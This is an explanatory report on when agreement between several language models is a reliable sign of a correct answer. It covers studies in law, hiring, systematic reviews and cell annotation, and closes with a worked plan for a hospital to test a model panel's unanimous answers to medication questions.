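*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions that law students and a legal team wrote and experts reviewed. Of these, 305 were multiple choice with four options, and the rest required a written answer. The models answered from memory, without searching the web.

| On the 305 multiple-choice questions | Share right |
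|---|---|
| At least one of the 15 models | 98.4% |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| Majority answer | 84.3% |
| Average model | 74.6% |
| Weakest model (Command R) | 57.7% |

In the study by Manrique and colleagues, the majority vote of 15 models was more accurate than 11 of them, and about ten percentage points more accurate than a model picked at random. The paper concludes that majority voting "does not help" because the models fail together, which is true for a user who already knows which model is best. The models' errors did overlap heavily. If 15 models of average accuracy had made independent errors, their majority would have been right at least 98% of the time.

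Weak models probably made the panel's vote less accurate. The four strongest models each scored above 85%, higher than the panel's vote. A vote among those four would better show whether strong models correct one another's mistakes in law, but the study doesn't report one.

If 15 programs guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions. The panel's 98.4% is therefore no better than chance, and it doesn't show that the panel only needs a better way to pick out the right answer.

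Unanimity was a much better sign that an answer was right. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all 15 were wrong on five, so their unanimous answers were right at least 95% of the time and the shared-error floor was at most 1.6%. But the models split on the other 205 questions. A lawyer who checked all of those would have found 43 of the majority's 48 errors, but would also have checked 162 answers that were right.

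### Did the models choose the same wrong option?

Manrique and colleagues report that, on average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. They don't explain how they counted questions that only one model missed. A single wrong answer always matches itself, so counting these questions at 100% would raise the average. There were 210 questions that at least one model missed. If 50 of these were missed by just one model and counted at 100%, the average for the other 160 would be 83%.

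The figure appears to be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, so it also isn't comparable with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found for pairs of models on the HELM leaderboard. This share is high even by chance, averaging 67% when two models guess among three wrong options. If 87% of the failing models choose one wrong option and the rest split evenly between the other two, a random pair of them matches about three quarters of the time, which is still far above the one-third expected by chance.

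Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, and found that the groups reflected the models' accuracy more than which company made them. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with Gemini more often than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Opus and Gemini were both right so often that they had to agree on at least 77% of the questions, so their agreement isn't evidence that they make the same mistakes.

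### Why local law is a hard case

Latin America has 18 Spanish-speaking civil-law countries, and their laws often deal with the same matters in similar words. A model trained on little text about a Colombian statute may fill the gap with a neighbouring country's rule, an older version of the statute or a general principle. Other models trained on the same web pages could easily fill it in the same way. Their agreement would then reflect which rule is most common online and would not show that the rule applies in Colombia.

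This explanation is plausible but untested, because the study has no matching questions about a legal system that the training text covers well. Such comparisons are currently hard to make. Manrique and colleagues cite a review that found 41 tests of language models on legal tasks. Only six covered Latin America, and all six were in Brazil and in Portuguese.

The hardest questions were difficult for several other reasons. Of the ten that the fewest models answered correctly, two were about a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, one was about a 2024 court ruling that probably came after the models' training, and one had a misprinted option that read "thirty percent (10%)". On two of the five questions that every model missed, the right option was "both" or "none", and the models tended to choose a more specific one.

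The missing resolution is the most worrying case for a lawyer, because models can agree about a document that none of them has read. Similarly, three models filled in times that were missing from clinical notes.

### Comparing written legal answers

Lawyers mostly need written answers, and the models did worse on those. AI judges compared each answer with an expert's and scored its correctness from 0 to 1. No model averaged more than 0.45. The score gives partial credit and can mark down a valid answer that differs from the expert's, so 0.45 doesn't mean that 45% of the answers were right. A legal team read a sample of the answers and judged 41.8% of them useful to a practising lawyer, while a separate AI judge put the figure at 8.8%.

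Counting agreement between written answers requires deciding which parts must match. Suppose three models all answer that a commercial agent may give up the payment due at the end of a contract, but each cites a different article. Their conclusions match each other and the expert's answer, so a count of conclusions gives full agreement. A lawyer who has to cite the law still has three articles to choose from and no majority for any of them. Overall, only 53% of the numbered citations were correct, and most of the others pointed to a real law that didn't support the claim.

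Measuring the overall similarity of the answers would avoid this choice, but it probably wouldn't work. Manrique and colleagues used a program to compare the meaning of each answer with the expert's. Average similarity scores ranged only from 0.70 to 0.72 across the 15 models, although their correctness ranged from 0.31 to 0.45. By that measure, almost any two legal answers that sound competent would seem to agree.

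Agreement might be more informative on exact details. Seven of the ten hardest written questions asked for the name of the judge behind a ruling or the number of an article. Names and numbers are easy to compare, and models that guess can give many different wrong answers, so they would be less likely to match by luck. The study doesn't measure how often models gave the same wrong name or number.

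### Twenty models read the same résumés

Kim and colleagues had 20 models from five companies rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, 1,800 pairs in all. The researchers rated 450 of the pairs themselves and treated the gap between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. The errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

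As with the university marks, some of that correlation may come from the human ratings. If two models and a human rater all made independent errors of the same typical size, the models' apparent errors would still correlate at 0.5, because both are measured against the same human rating.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which every firm advertises the same job and interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. With 20 firms using different models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

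The 20% isn't an error rate. If all 20 firms judged perfectly, they would all interview the same quarter of applicants and correctly reject the other 75%. The résumés also came from three fields, so many applicants were probably a poor fit for any one job. The simulation shows that different models often reject the same people, but it doesn't measure how many of them deserved an interview.

### Why repeated rejection looks like corroboration

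Someone rejected for 20 jobs may conclude that 20 employers found them unsuitable. An employer who sees a long gap on their résumé may conclude the same. Whether they are right depends on how independent the rejections were.

Suppose half of all applicants are suitable, and a screening model rejects 90% of the unsuitable ones and 30% of the suitable ones. After one rejection, an applicant is 75% likely to be unsuitable. If three firms use models with these error rates and their errors are independent, three rejections raise the probability to 96%. If all three firms use the same model on the same résumé for similar jobs, the later rejections add no information, and the probability stays at 75%. Different models with correlated errors would give a probability between 75% and 96%.

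Mistakes in hiring are also harder to detect than mistakes in medicine or teaching. A firm sees only its own model's rating of a candidate, so it can't tell whether other models disagree, and it never sees the work of the people it rejected. If every model underrates candidates with the same kind of career, firms will keep hiring acceptable people and have no reason to suspect a problem.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company whose models score applicants on how they play online games. These are not language models. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got ten negative recommendations, more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation where people applied more widely, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere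 below 0.1%, while ten would have been enough if the decisions were independent.

This is probably partly because the models shared evidence. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for up to 330 days. If someone played badly one afternoon, those results could count against them in every application for most of a year. Ten rejections based on the same results are much closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

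*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects to the idea that a shared algorithm shuts people out of work, because firms with jobs to fill choose from whoever is still available. A firm may therefore hire someone whom an earlier firm passed over, even if both use the same algorithm. This is a good reason not to read Kim and colleagues' 20% as a forecast of unemployment, since their simulation gave every firm a fixed cutoff. But the objection doesn't make the rejections better evidence about the applicant, because a shared mistake would still lead firms to choose the same people last.

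Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which each firm could hire only one person. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job if the firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if every firm used the same model. Firms were best at hiring the people whom human raters had scored highest when they used the latest model from each AI company. Those models agreed with one another more than randomly chosen ones did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

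### Finding studies for a systematic review

A systematic review gathers all the research on a question, and reviewers often have to read thousands of abstracts to find the relevant studies. Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade tested three small models from 2024 (GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) on 28 medical reviews with 66,622 records (*Large language model-based multiagent collaboration for abstract screening toward automated systematic reviews*, 2026). Each model judged whether an abstract met the review's criteria and gave reasons. Another program turned every answer into a score, and the researchers used the scores to put the most promising abstracts first.

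The paper's best method is called majority voting, but it averages the three models' scores instead of counting votes. The table shows how much reading each method would save, compared with reading in random order, if reviewers stopped after finding 95% of the relevant studies.

| Method | 20 reviews of treatments | 8 reviews of diagnostic tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 48% | 53% |
| Average of three models | 61% | 68% |
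| Average after the models read one another's answers | 59% | 58% |

Averaging the models' scores beat the best single model by 13 to 15 points, a much clearer gain than voting gave in the exam studies. The models' scores correlated at only about 0.5, so each model could add something. Letting the models read one another's answers made their scores more alike and greatly helped the weakest model, Haiku, whose saving on the treatment reviews rose from 43% to 60%. But averaging the revised answers worked less well than averaging the originals.

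Some of the gain may come from averaging alone. Turning written answers into scores adds noise, and averaging any three scores removes some of it. Comparing the three models with one model given three differently worded prompts would show how much of the gain comes from using different models.

Reviewers wouldn't know when they had found 95% of the relevant studies, so the savings are theoretical. Stopping there also loses one relevant study in 20. If all three models misread the same criterion, the lost studies could all be of one kind, such as trials in children, which would bias the review's conclusions. The paper measures how well the combined scores rank abstracts, but not how often a study is irrelevant when all three models reject it. Reviewers would need to know that before leaving such a study unread.

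### Copying data out of the studies

In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) tested a later step with stronger models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extracted 384 details, 48 from each of eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients. The researchers suggest that people could check the details on which the models disagree.

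Each model alone got about 85% of the details fully right. Both were fully right on 315 details, both wrong on 15 and both incomplete on 28. If their answers matched in all 43 of those failures, an agreed answer was fully right 88% of the time, so agreement may have added only about three points. In total, both models gave wrong or incomplete answers on 45 details, compared with about eight if their errors had been independent.

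The study's abstract reports that at least one of the two models got 95.1% of details fully right, but the paper's own breakdown adds up to 88.3%. The models therefore made up for each other's errors less often than the abstract suggests. GPT fell short on 56 details, and Gemini got only 11 of those fully right.

Many of the shared failures were omissions, such as giving an average without its range, and 11 of the 28 incomplete pairs came from a single study. The models may have struggled with how that study presented its results. They could also have read the grading rules less strictly than the researchers did. If so, clearer instructions might fix more errors than adding another model would.

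### Naming types of cell

Biologists can measure which genes are active in each of thousands of cells. Software groups cells with similar activity into clusters, and someone then has to identify the cell type of each cluster, such as a type of immune cell. In *Large Language Model Consensus Substantially Improves the Cell Type Annotation Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and Chen (2026) had several language models name each cluster's cell type and discuss their answers. Across 50 data sets from 26 tissues, this averaged 77.3% accuracy, compared with 61.3% for the best earlier method.

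That is a large gain on varied data, but some of it may come from using better models than the earlier method did, and some from the discussion. Comparing the panel's results with those of its best single model would show how much the consensus itself added.

The procedure also flags uncertain clusters for an expert. According to the software's documentation, *Why Choose Consensus?*, it uses the share of models that agree and Shannon entropy, which is 0 when all the answers match and rises as they spread out. If five models split 3–2 or 3–1–1, 60% agree in both cases, but the entropy is 0.97 for the first split and 1.37 for the second. Entropy can therefore distinguish a split between two likely cell types from wider disagreement.

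*CellTypeAI* (2026) reports that combining answers brought little benefit on one set of blood cells, where the best single model reached 94.4% accuracy. Accuracy had no clear relationship with how many times the researchers repeated the prompt. If the combined answers came from repeated prompts to one model, this result fits the Yang study, because repetition can't add knowledge that the model lacks. The best model also made so few errors on this set that there was little room for improvement.

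### What made agreement useful

The models were given the evidence in abstract screening and cell naming, but in the Colombian test they had to rely on what they had learned about the law in training. Models trained on similar text are likely to lack the same facts, while reading errors may vary more from model to model. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models in the knee-surgery study had the full papers and still fell short on the same details.

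How the answers were combined probably mattered too. In screening, each model gave a graded score on several criteria, so a slightly lower score from one model could move an abstract down the list without removing it. A vote on a legal question discards these differences in degree, and a detail copied from a paper is either complete or incomplete. The three screening models were also closer in ability than the 15 in the Colombian panel, where weak models had as many votes as strong ones.

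Both favourable studies also used the models' answers in a less demanding way. The screening scores determine what people read first, and the cell-naming software sends doubtful clusters to an expert. None of these studies changed one feature at a time, so they can't show which feature mattered most. A simple first test would be to give the 15 models the Colombian statutes and ask the same questions again. If the shared mistakes mostly disappeared, gaps in memory probably caused them.

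## Can agreement be made a better signal?

Agreement can become a better signal, but no method that only compares or recombines the models' answers can correct a mistake that every model makes. Choosing less similar models makes such mistakes rarer. Correcting one takes information that the models don't have, such as the current guideline or a specialist's examination of the patient. Similarly, Manrique and colleagues expect answers about Colombian law to become more reliable through better models or by being tied to source documents, but not through consensus.

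### Choosing models that make different mistakes

Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, tested whether mixing model families makes agreement more reliable. They gave each model a picture and a description of one object in it, such as "a car that is not silver", and asked it to draw a box around that object. Each picture also contained at least two similar objects that didn't fit the description.

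Across eight models, the average correlation between errors was 0.47 for models from different families and 0.63 for models from the same family. In a panel of a Qwen, a Gemma and a GLM model, the answer was right 31% of the time when no two models agreed, 60% when two agreed and 85% when all three did.

The gain might have come just from asking three times, so Sato and colleagues compared three ways of getting three answers. Accuracy here is an average over three standards for how closely the box must fit.

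| Source of the three answers | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy after combining | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen model, asked three times | 49.9% | 50.4% | not reported |
| Three Qwen models | 50.0% | 52.5% | 0.62 |
| Three models from different families | 49.2% | 54.6% | 0.47 |

Mixing families roughly doubled the gain from combining different models. But in that task, everything a model needs is in the picture, whereas doctors and lawyers often ask about facts that models from different families may all lack. On MMLU-Pro, Chen found almost the same error correlation between families as within them. So a hospital can't assume that mixing families would help as much with its questions.

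In the picture test, a second panel, with a stronger Qwen model, still picked the wrong place in 30% of the pictures. In 72% of those failures, none of the three models had found the right object, so no way of choosing among their answers could have helped. The panel beat its best member by 4.3 points in pictures with two or three similar objects, but by only 0.2 points in pictures with seven or more. Only 129 pictures were that crowded, so the exact gap is uncertain.

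Choosing models only because they differ can backfire, since weak models also differ from strong ones. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) compared ways of choosing a panel for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Picking the five most accurate models favoured OpenAI models with overlapping errors and gave a 17.0% error rate. A rule that penalised all overlap added weak models too early and levelled off at about 17.3%. The best rule added whichever model's votes added most to what the votes already collected showed about the right answer. It reached 16.3%, or seven fewer errors per 1,000 questions than the five most accurate models made. This rule needs questions with known answers to choose the panel.

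### Measuring a second model's surprise

A model can be very confident in a wrong answer, and its confidence then gives no warning of the error. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, run the answer through a second model and measure how unlikely that model would be to produce the same wording.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer but writes nothing. A program records the probability, p, that the second model gave to each of the answer's T tokens, and calculates the cross-model perplexity:

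perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × the sum of log p over all T tokens)

For a one-token answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the token's probability. Suppose the first model says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. If the second model gives "1942" a probability of 0.01, the perplexity is 100, which suggests a mistake. If it gives the correct answer, "1941", a probability of 0.8, that answer's perplexity is 1.25.

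Gorbett and Jana tested 15 pairs of models on MMLU, measuring the second model's perplexity on the first model's answers. For a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right answer, perplexity was higher for the wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer only 59% of the time. The advantage was smaller on school mathematics (62% against 58%), and on trivia questions the first model's own uncertainty worked better.

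The method can detect confident errors. For one pair of models on MMLU, average perplexity was 154 times as high when only the first model was wrong as when both were right, while the first model's own uncertainty hardly changed. But a few extreme values can dominate such an average, so this result doesn't show what share of confident errors a user would catch.

Perplexity is a poor warning sign when both models make the same mistake. If both have learned a withdrawn drug dose, the second model will assign that dose a high probability, so the perplexity will be low. On trivia questions that came with a passage to read, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B were almost equally accurate, and perplexity did worse than chance (42%). Gorbett and Jana say the signal fails when the two models have similar gaps in their knowledge or nearly the same accuracy.

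Comparing two written answers worked at least as well. When the second model wrote its own answer and a program checked whether the two matched, the figure was 76% on MMLU, compared with 75% for perplexity on the same pairs. On school mathematics it was 90%, compared with 62%. The main advantage of perplexity is that reading an answer takes less computing than writing one. This matters to a company that screens millions of answers, but a doctor with one difficult question can easily get a second answer. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to leading models.

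### Learning which agreements to trust

A program can learn when agreement between models is trustworthy by training on questions with known answers. It might learn, for example, that two models that give the same answer are usually right about sums but often wrong about popular myths.

*Learning to Trust the Crowd* trained such a program on the responses of three small models to about 3,200 questions. The program chose among the responses using each one's similarity to the others, the model's stated confidence and past accuracy on that test, and a score for the quality of the reasoning. On 800 new questions, its choice was right 60.3% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for a majority vote. It chose a popular falsehood on 26.1% of the misconception questions, compared with 36.4% for the majority vote.

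Patterns of agreement were most useful when combined with other evidence, such as each model's record. A simpler version of the program scored 59.1% with all the information. With only the measures of how similar the responses were, it scored 56.2%, barely more than the best single model. Without those measures, it scored 54.0%.

These results need independent confirmation. One example in the paper describes most of the models repeating a vaccine myth while two others give a careful answer, which is impossible in a panel of three.

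The program always chooses one of the three responses, so if all three are wrong, its choice is wrong too. It could still warn the user by giving the answer a low probability when similar agreement was often wrong in training. But it can learn this only from labelled examples of the same problem, and its training data won't include examples that reflect a guideline change made last month. Its owner would also have to retrain it whenever one of the models changed.

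### Letting the models discuss

When models read one another's answers, a model that is right can correct the others, but the others can also lead it to switch to a wrong answer. In *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, Gupta (2026) measured how strongly the majority affects a single model. GPT-4.1 mini read three reports about a made-up record, such as the status of a warehouse delivery, and chose which of two values to store. The prompt warned that the reports could be wrong and gave no other evidence.

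| Wrong reports among the three | Times GPT-4.1 mini chose the wrong value, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 95 |
| 3 | 96 |

Following the majority was reasonable, since the model had no other evidence. But its answer added no information to the three reports, so treating it as a fourth independent report would count the same evidence twice.

Models in a debate also have their own knowledge, but they still lose much of their independence. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of the same small model answer questions and then revise their answers after reading one another's. For comparison, three copies reconsidered the same questions the same number of times without seeing the others' answers. The researchers repeated this with three different models.

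For two of the three models, three rounds of debate between copies of the same model were about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the copies' first answers. The gain for the third model was too small to be sure of. But after debating, all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than when they worked separately. On questions where the copies had disagreed at first, three copies that debated for 12 rounds counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that worked separately.

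Debate mostly turned narrow majorities into unanimous ones. When a 2–1 split became unanimous, the models settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. Suppose three independent models are each right 70% of the time. By the formula for a majority's lead, the majority answer is right 70% of the time after a 2–1 vote and 93% of the time after a 3–0 vote. If the third model gives in to the other two, their answer still has a 70% chance of being right, but a user who sees only the final 3–0 vote will think the chance is 93%.

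A written argument doesn't prove that a model changed its answer for a good reason. Batra and colleagues made models answer immediately after reading the other answers, before writing any reasoning. Among responses that switched answers in debate, 49% to 65% already favoured the new answer at that point, depending on the model. When models reconsidered alone, the figure was 13% to 35%. In many cases, the reasoning that followed probably justified a choice the model had already made.

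Discussion can be a reasonable way to improve an answer, and stronger models may benefit more from it. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini corrected a wrong majority 34% and 30% of the time, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) adjusted for how much support a model's first answer had, and found that helpful switches were more common than harmful ones when at least one other model was right.

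Two obvious safeguards have had disappointing results. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), telling models they would earn a payoff for each correct answer didn't significantly reduce switches from right answers to wrong ones. Mixing different models didn't reliably protect the right answer either. In *SLMJury* (2026), a small Qwen model alone judged answers correctly 87.8% of the time, but a debate between it and two weaker models was right only 84.5% of the time. If all the models start with the same mistake, there may be no model to argue against it, and some debates in *SLMJury* ended as soon as the models all agreed.

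### Checking the answer against a source

Gupta also tested whether occasional checks against the true record could correct a wrong consensus. The test used 16 stored copies of a record, 14 of them wrong. At most steps, the model read three randomly chosen copies and rewrote one. At 12 of the 128 steps, a program looked up the true value and wrote it into one randomly chosen copy.

The checks came all at the start, evenly spread or all at the end, and GPT-4.1 mini and the smaller GPT-4.1 nano each had 18 runs per schedule. The differences between schedules were too uncertain to show that timing mattered. When mini's checks all came at the start, every copy agreed by the end in 17 of the 18 runs, but in six of those 17 they agreed on a wrong answer despite 12 correct look-ups.

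The corrections failed in those runs because each changed only one copy, and the model could later overwrite it after reading other copies that were still wrong. Looking up the true value once and writing it into all 16 copies would have removed the error. A check against a reliable source should therefore settle the answer instead of counting as one more vote.

Gupta's source was always right, and each question had a single recorded value. A doctor or lawyer must find the right document and then work out how it applies to the case. Still, a document can supply information the whole panel lacks, such as the dose on the current label or the wording of the statute now in force. Someone has to open the document rather than rely on a model's citation, since only about half of the numbered citations in the Colombian study were correct.

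Consulting a document won't correct an error in it. In the radiology experiment, reading the same report moved the models towards the same wrong answer on some questions. A guideline also can't supply a missing fact about a patient, such as the tumour fragment that most of the radiology models mistook for a blood clot. A clinician may find such a fact by examining the patient or ordering a test. Doctors also share fewer of the models' mistakes than other models do, so a doctor's separate opinion can add more than another model's.

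### Why disagreement is safer to act on than agreement

Sending disputed cases to a person can prevent errors even when it would be unsafe to leave the agreed ones unchecked. Suppose three models each suggest a drug dose for ten patients, and a pharmacist notices every wrong dose they check.

| Patients | Do all three models agree? | Majority's dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Yes | Right |
| 7 | Yes | Wrong |
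| 8 | No | Right |
| 9 and 10 | No | Wrong |

In a small hospital, the pharmacist has time to check only three doses. If she picks them at random, she finds 0.9 of the three errors on average, so about two wrong doses reach patients. If she checks the three patients on whom the models disagree, she finds two of the errors, and only patient 7 gets a wrong dose.

In a large hospital, the pharmacist checks all ten doses, and no wrong dose reaches a patient. To save time, the hospital then stops checking doses on which the models agree. The pharmacist now checks doses for only three patients, the same three as in the small hospital, and patient 7 gets a wrong dose. Checking only the doses on which the models disagree cuts wrong doses from about two to one in the small hospital but raises them from zero to one in the large hospital.

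Suppose the models also agreed on wrong doses for patients 5 and 6. Checking the disputed doses would still find two errors, compared with an average of 1.5 for random checks, but the unchecked doses would include three errors instead of one. The small hospital can therefore benefit from checking disputed doses without knowing exactly how often the models share a mistake, while the large hospital needs to know this before it stops checking any doses.

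The picture test by Sato and colleagues shows the same asymmetry in real data. Their published percentages imply that the models all gave different answers on 131 of 1,070 pictures, and that the Qwen model was wrong on 91 of those. Checking 131 pictures at random would have found only about 41 of its errors. But Qwen was wrong on about 246 of the 939 pictures where at least two models agreed, so accepting its answers on those without a check would have let through nearly three quarters of its errors.

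Disagreement can also show when to ask more models. Liu asked two models first and consulted two more only if the first two disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the full panel's accuracy of 95.6% with an average of 2.2 answers per problem instead of four. This put little accuracy at risk because when the first two models agree, the other two can at most tie the vote. A person with the right document could still overrule all four models, but would never see the problem if shown only those on which the models disagreed.

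Checking disputed cases first would not help if the models shared most of their errors, which might happen after a guideline changes. If the models had agreed on wrong doses for all of patients 1 to 7, checking three doses at random would find 2.7 errors on average, while checking the disputed doses would find two.

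## What must be tested before agreement guides a decision?

Anyone who wants to act on agreement between models has to test how reliable it is in the setting where they will use it. The same three models marked students' work far more accurately at Cambridge than at Manchester Metropolitan, and accuracy on medication questions could vary as much between hospitals.

In this made-up case, doctors and nurses send a hospital's pharmacists about 30 medication questions a day. The hospital wants to put each question to three language models. If all three agree, their answer will go straight to the person who asked, without review. If they don't, a pharmacist will answer.

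### How many errors are tolerable?

If the models are unanimous on 60% of questions, the hospital will release 18 answers a day, or about 6,600 a year. An error rate of 1% would mean 66 wrong answers a year. Most might do little harm, so the hospital also needs a lower limit for errors that could seriously injure a patient. A limit of 0.1% would still allow six or seven such errors a year.

The hospital has to use judgment to choose its limits, because statistics can't determine them. The most useful comparison is with the pharmacists' error rate. If they get 0.5% of these questions wrong, a 1% limit would allow twice as many errors in exchange for the time saved. Someone accountable for patient safety should decide whether that is acceptable before anyone sees the models' results.

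As with the written legal answers, the hospital must also decide which parts of an answer have to match. When Apartsin and Aperstein used agreement to accept labels for clinical notes, their program compared only the most important fields. A person later checked some of the other fields and found that 92% of the durations, 86% of the frequencies and 77% of the conditions attached to an action were right. For a medication answer, every detail that a nurse would act on has to match.

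### Real questions and independent reference answers

The test should use questions that staff really asked, in the order they arrived. Picking clear or interesting ones would leave out questions that are vague, lack the patient's weight or misspell a drug name. For some questions, the right answer will be that the pharmacist needs more information, and the test should count an answer that confidently gives a dose as an error.

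Two pharmacists should then answer each question separately, without seeing what the models wrote, and a third should settle any differences. Seeing a suggested answer can greatly change an expert's judgement. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The very experienced readers were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. If the pharmacists read the panel's answers before writing their own, some of the panel's errors would probably end up in the answer key.

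Models asked to check their own answers would miss many of the errors. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six small models to check answers to questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Hiding the original answer and asking again didn't solve the problem, because the new answer contained the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time. All six models were also more likely to accept their own mistakes than other models' mistakes. A different model might therefore be a better checker, but it could still make the same error.

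### Fixing the panel before the test

Before comparing any answers with the reference, the hospital should write down the model versions, the prompts, whether the models can search the web, the rule a program will use to match answers, and how many models must agree. If it tries many combinations of these and reports the best, that result will be partly due to luck.

For example, suppose the hospital tries 20 prompts, each on a different set of 100 unanimous answers, and the true error rate is 3% for all of them. Each prompt has about a 5% chance of showing no errors, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 62%. The hospital could then release answers from a prompt that made no errors in testing but is wrong 3% of the time. It can try as many prompts as it likes if it compares them on questions that are not in the final test and uses that test only for the prompt it chooses.

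### How many unanimous answers to check

If pharmacists check 300 unanimous answers and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate all 300 answers would be right about 5% of the time. This 1% is the upper 95% confidence limit. When no errors are found, dividing 3 by the number of answers checked gives a good estimate of the limit. If the pharmacists instead find three errors, the observed rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

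A good panel can easily fail by bad luck if the test requires a perfect score. The table lists how many unanimous answers the hospital must check to show that the error rate is below 1%, depending on how many errors it allows. The last column gives the chance that a panel with a true error rate of 0.2% passes.

| Errors allowed | Unanimous answers to check | Questions to collect, at 60% coverage | Chance that the good panel passes |
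|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 500 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | about 790 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | about 1,050 | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | about 1,290 | 93% |

The hospital has to choose a row in advance. If it starts with 299 answers, finds an error and keeps adding questions until the result looks acceptable, the 95% limit no longer holds.

Testing a stricter limit requires far more data. To show that fewer than 0.1% of unanimous answers contain seriously harmful errors, the pharmacists would have to check 2,995 unanimous answers and find no such errors. The raters must also agree on what counts as serious, and the radiologists in the 34-model experiment hardly agreed on this. The hospital should give its raters the patient's details and clear definitions, then measure how well they agree.

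These numbers assume that each question is a separate piece of evidence. Ten questions about the same patient and drug provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones, because the models may get all ten wrong for the same reason.

### Children need their own sample

If 5% of the questions are about children, about 15 of 300 unanimous answers will concern a child. Even if all 15 are right, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate for children is 18%. The overall result would look excellent even if the models were wrong on nearly one in five questions about children.

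To show that the error rate for questions about children is below 1%, the hospital needs 299 answers with no errors, the same number it needs for the hospital as a whole. An ordinary sample would have to contain about 10,000 questions to include that many about children. The hospital can instead collect extra questions about children, from past years or from a children's hospital, and weight them correctly when it calculates the overall error rate. Questions from another hospital may differ from its own, so they are useful but weaker evidence than local ones.

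The same applies to pregnant patients, patients with failing kidneys and topics such as chemotherapy. Few hospitals could test every group this thoroughly. A practical solution is to release unanimous answers only for the groups and drugs with enough evidence and keep sending the rest to a pharmacist.

### Checking only the disagreements

A hospital's pharmacists may already review the answers on which the models disagree, but testing the panel on those answers alone would not show how often the models agree on a wrong answer. Of 1,000 questions, the models might be unanimous on 600 and split on 400. The pharmacists could review all 400 split answers and correct every mistake, and their results would be the same whether the 600 unanimous answers contained no errors or 60.

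The pharmacists therefore have to check a random sample of unanimous answers before the hospital releases any, and keep doing so afterwards.

### Is the panel better than one model?

A hospital should compare the panel's unanimous answers with the best single model's most confident answers, releasing the same share of questions from each. If the single model's answers are all released, the panel will almost certainly be safer, because its answers are withheld when the models differ. That comparison is unfair, since the single model's doubtful answers could be withheld too.

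A program can measure a model's confidence by reading the probabilities the model gave to the words in its answer, prompting the model to estimate how likely the answer is to be right, or comparing repeated answers. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) tested nine measures on five models and three sets of medical image questions, and none was best throughout. The hospital should therefore choose a measure by testing them on its practice questions, as it did with the prompts.

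The difference between the panel and the single model may be too small to detect. Suppose each releases 600 of 1,000 answers, and 12 of the panel's and 15 of the single model's are wrong. If both released wrong answers to the same ten questions, their errors differ on only seven others, two by the panel and five by the single model. Seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 45% of the time. With a result like this, the hospital has no good reason to pay for three models instead of one.

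### Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold that limits errors on future cases. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a related method called Learn-then-Test, which works like this:

1. Give each labelled question a score, such as the model's confidence or the share of the panel that agrees.
2. For each possible threshold, count the answers that pass it and the share of those that are wrong.
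3. Calculate an upper limit for the true error rate at each threshold, and make the limit stricter the more thresholds there are to test.
4. Choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping its upper limit within the tolerable error rate. If no threshold qualifies, accept nothing without review.

Testing more thresholds requires more labeled answers. If the hospital tests only unanimity, 299 answers with no errors are enough to show an error rate below 1%. If it also tests agreement between two of the three models, each threshold needs 368 answers with no errors to qualify. With 100 thresholds, each needs 757.

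In exchange, the hospital is guaranteed at least a 95% chance that the threshold chosen from the labelled questions has a true error rate within the limit. The models' errors don't have to be independent, because the experts' labels reveal the errors that the models share. But the guarantee applies to the average over all accepted answers, so the error rate for children could still be far above the limit.

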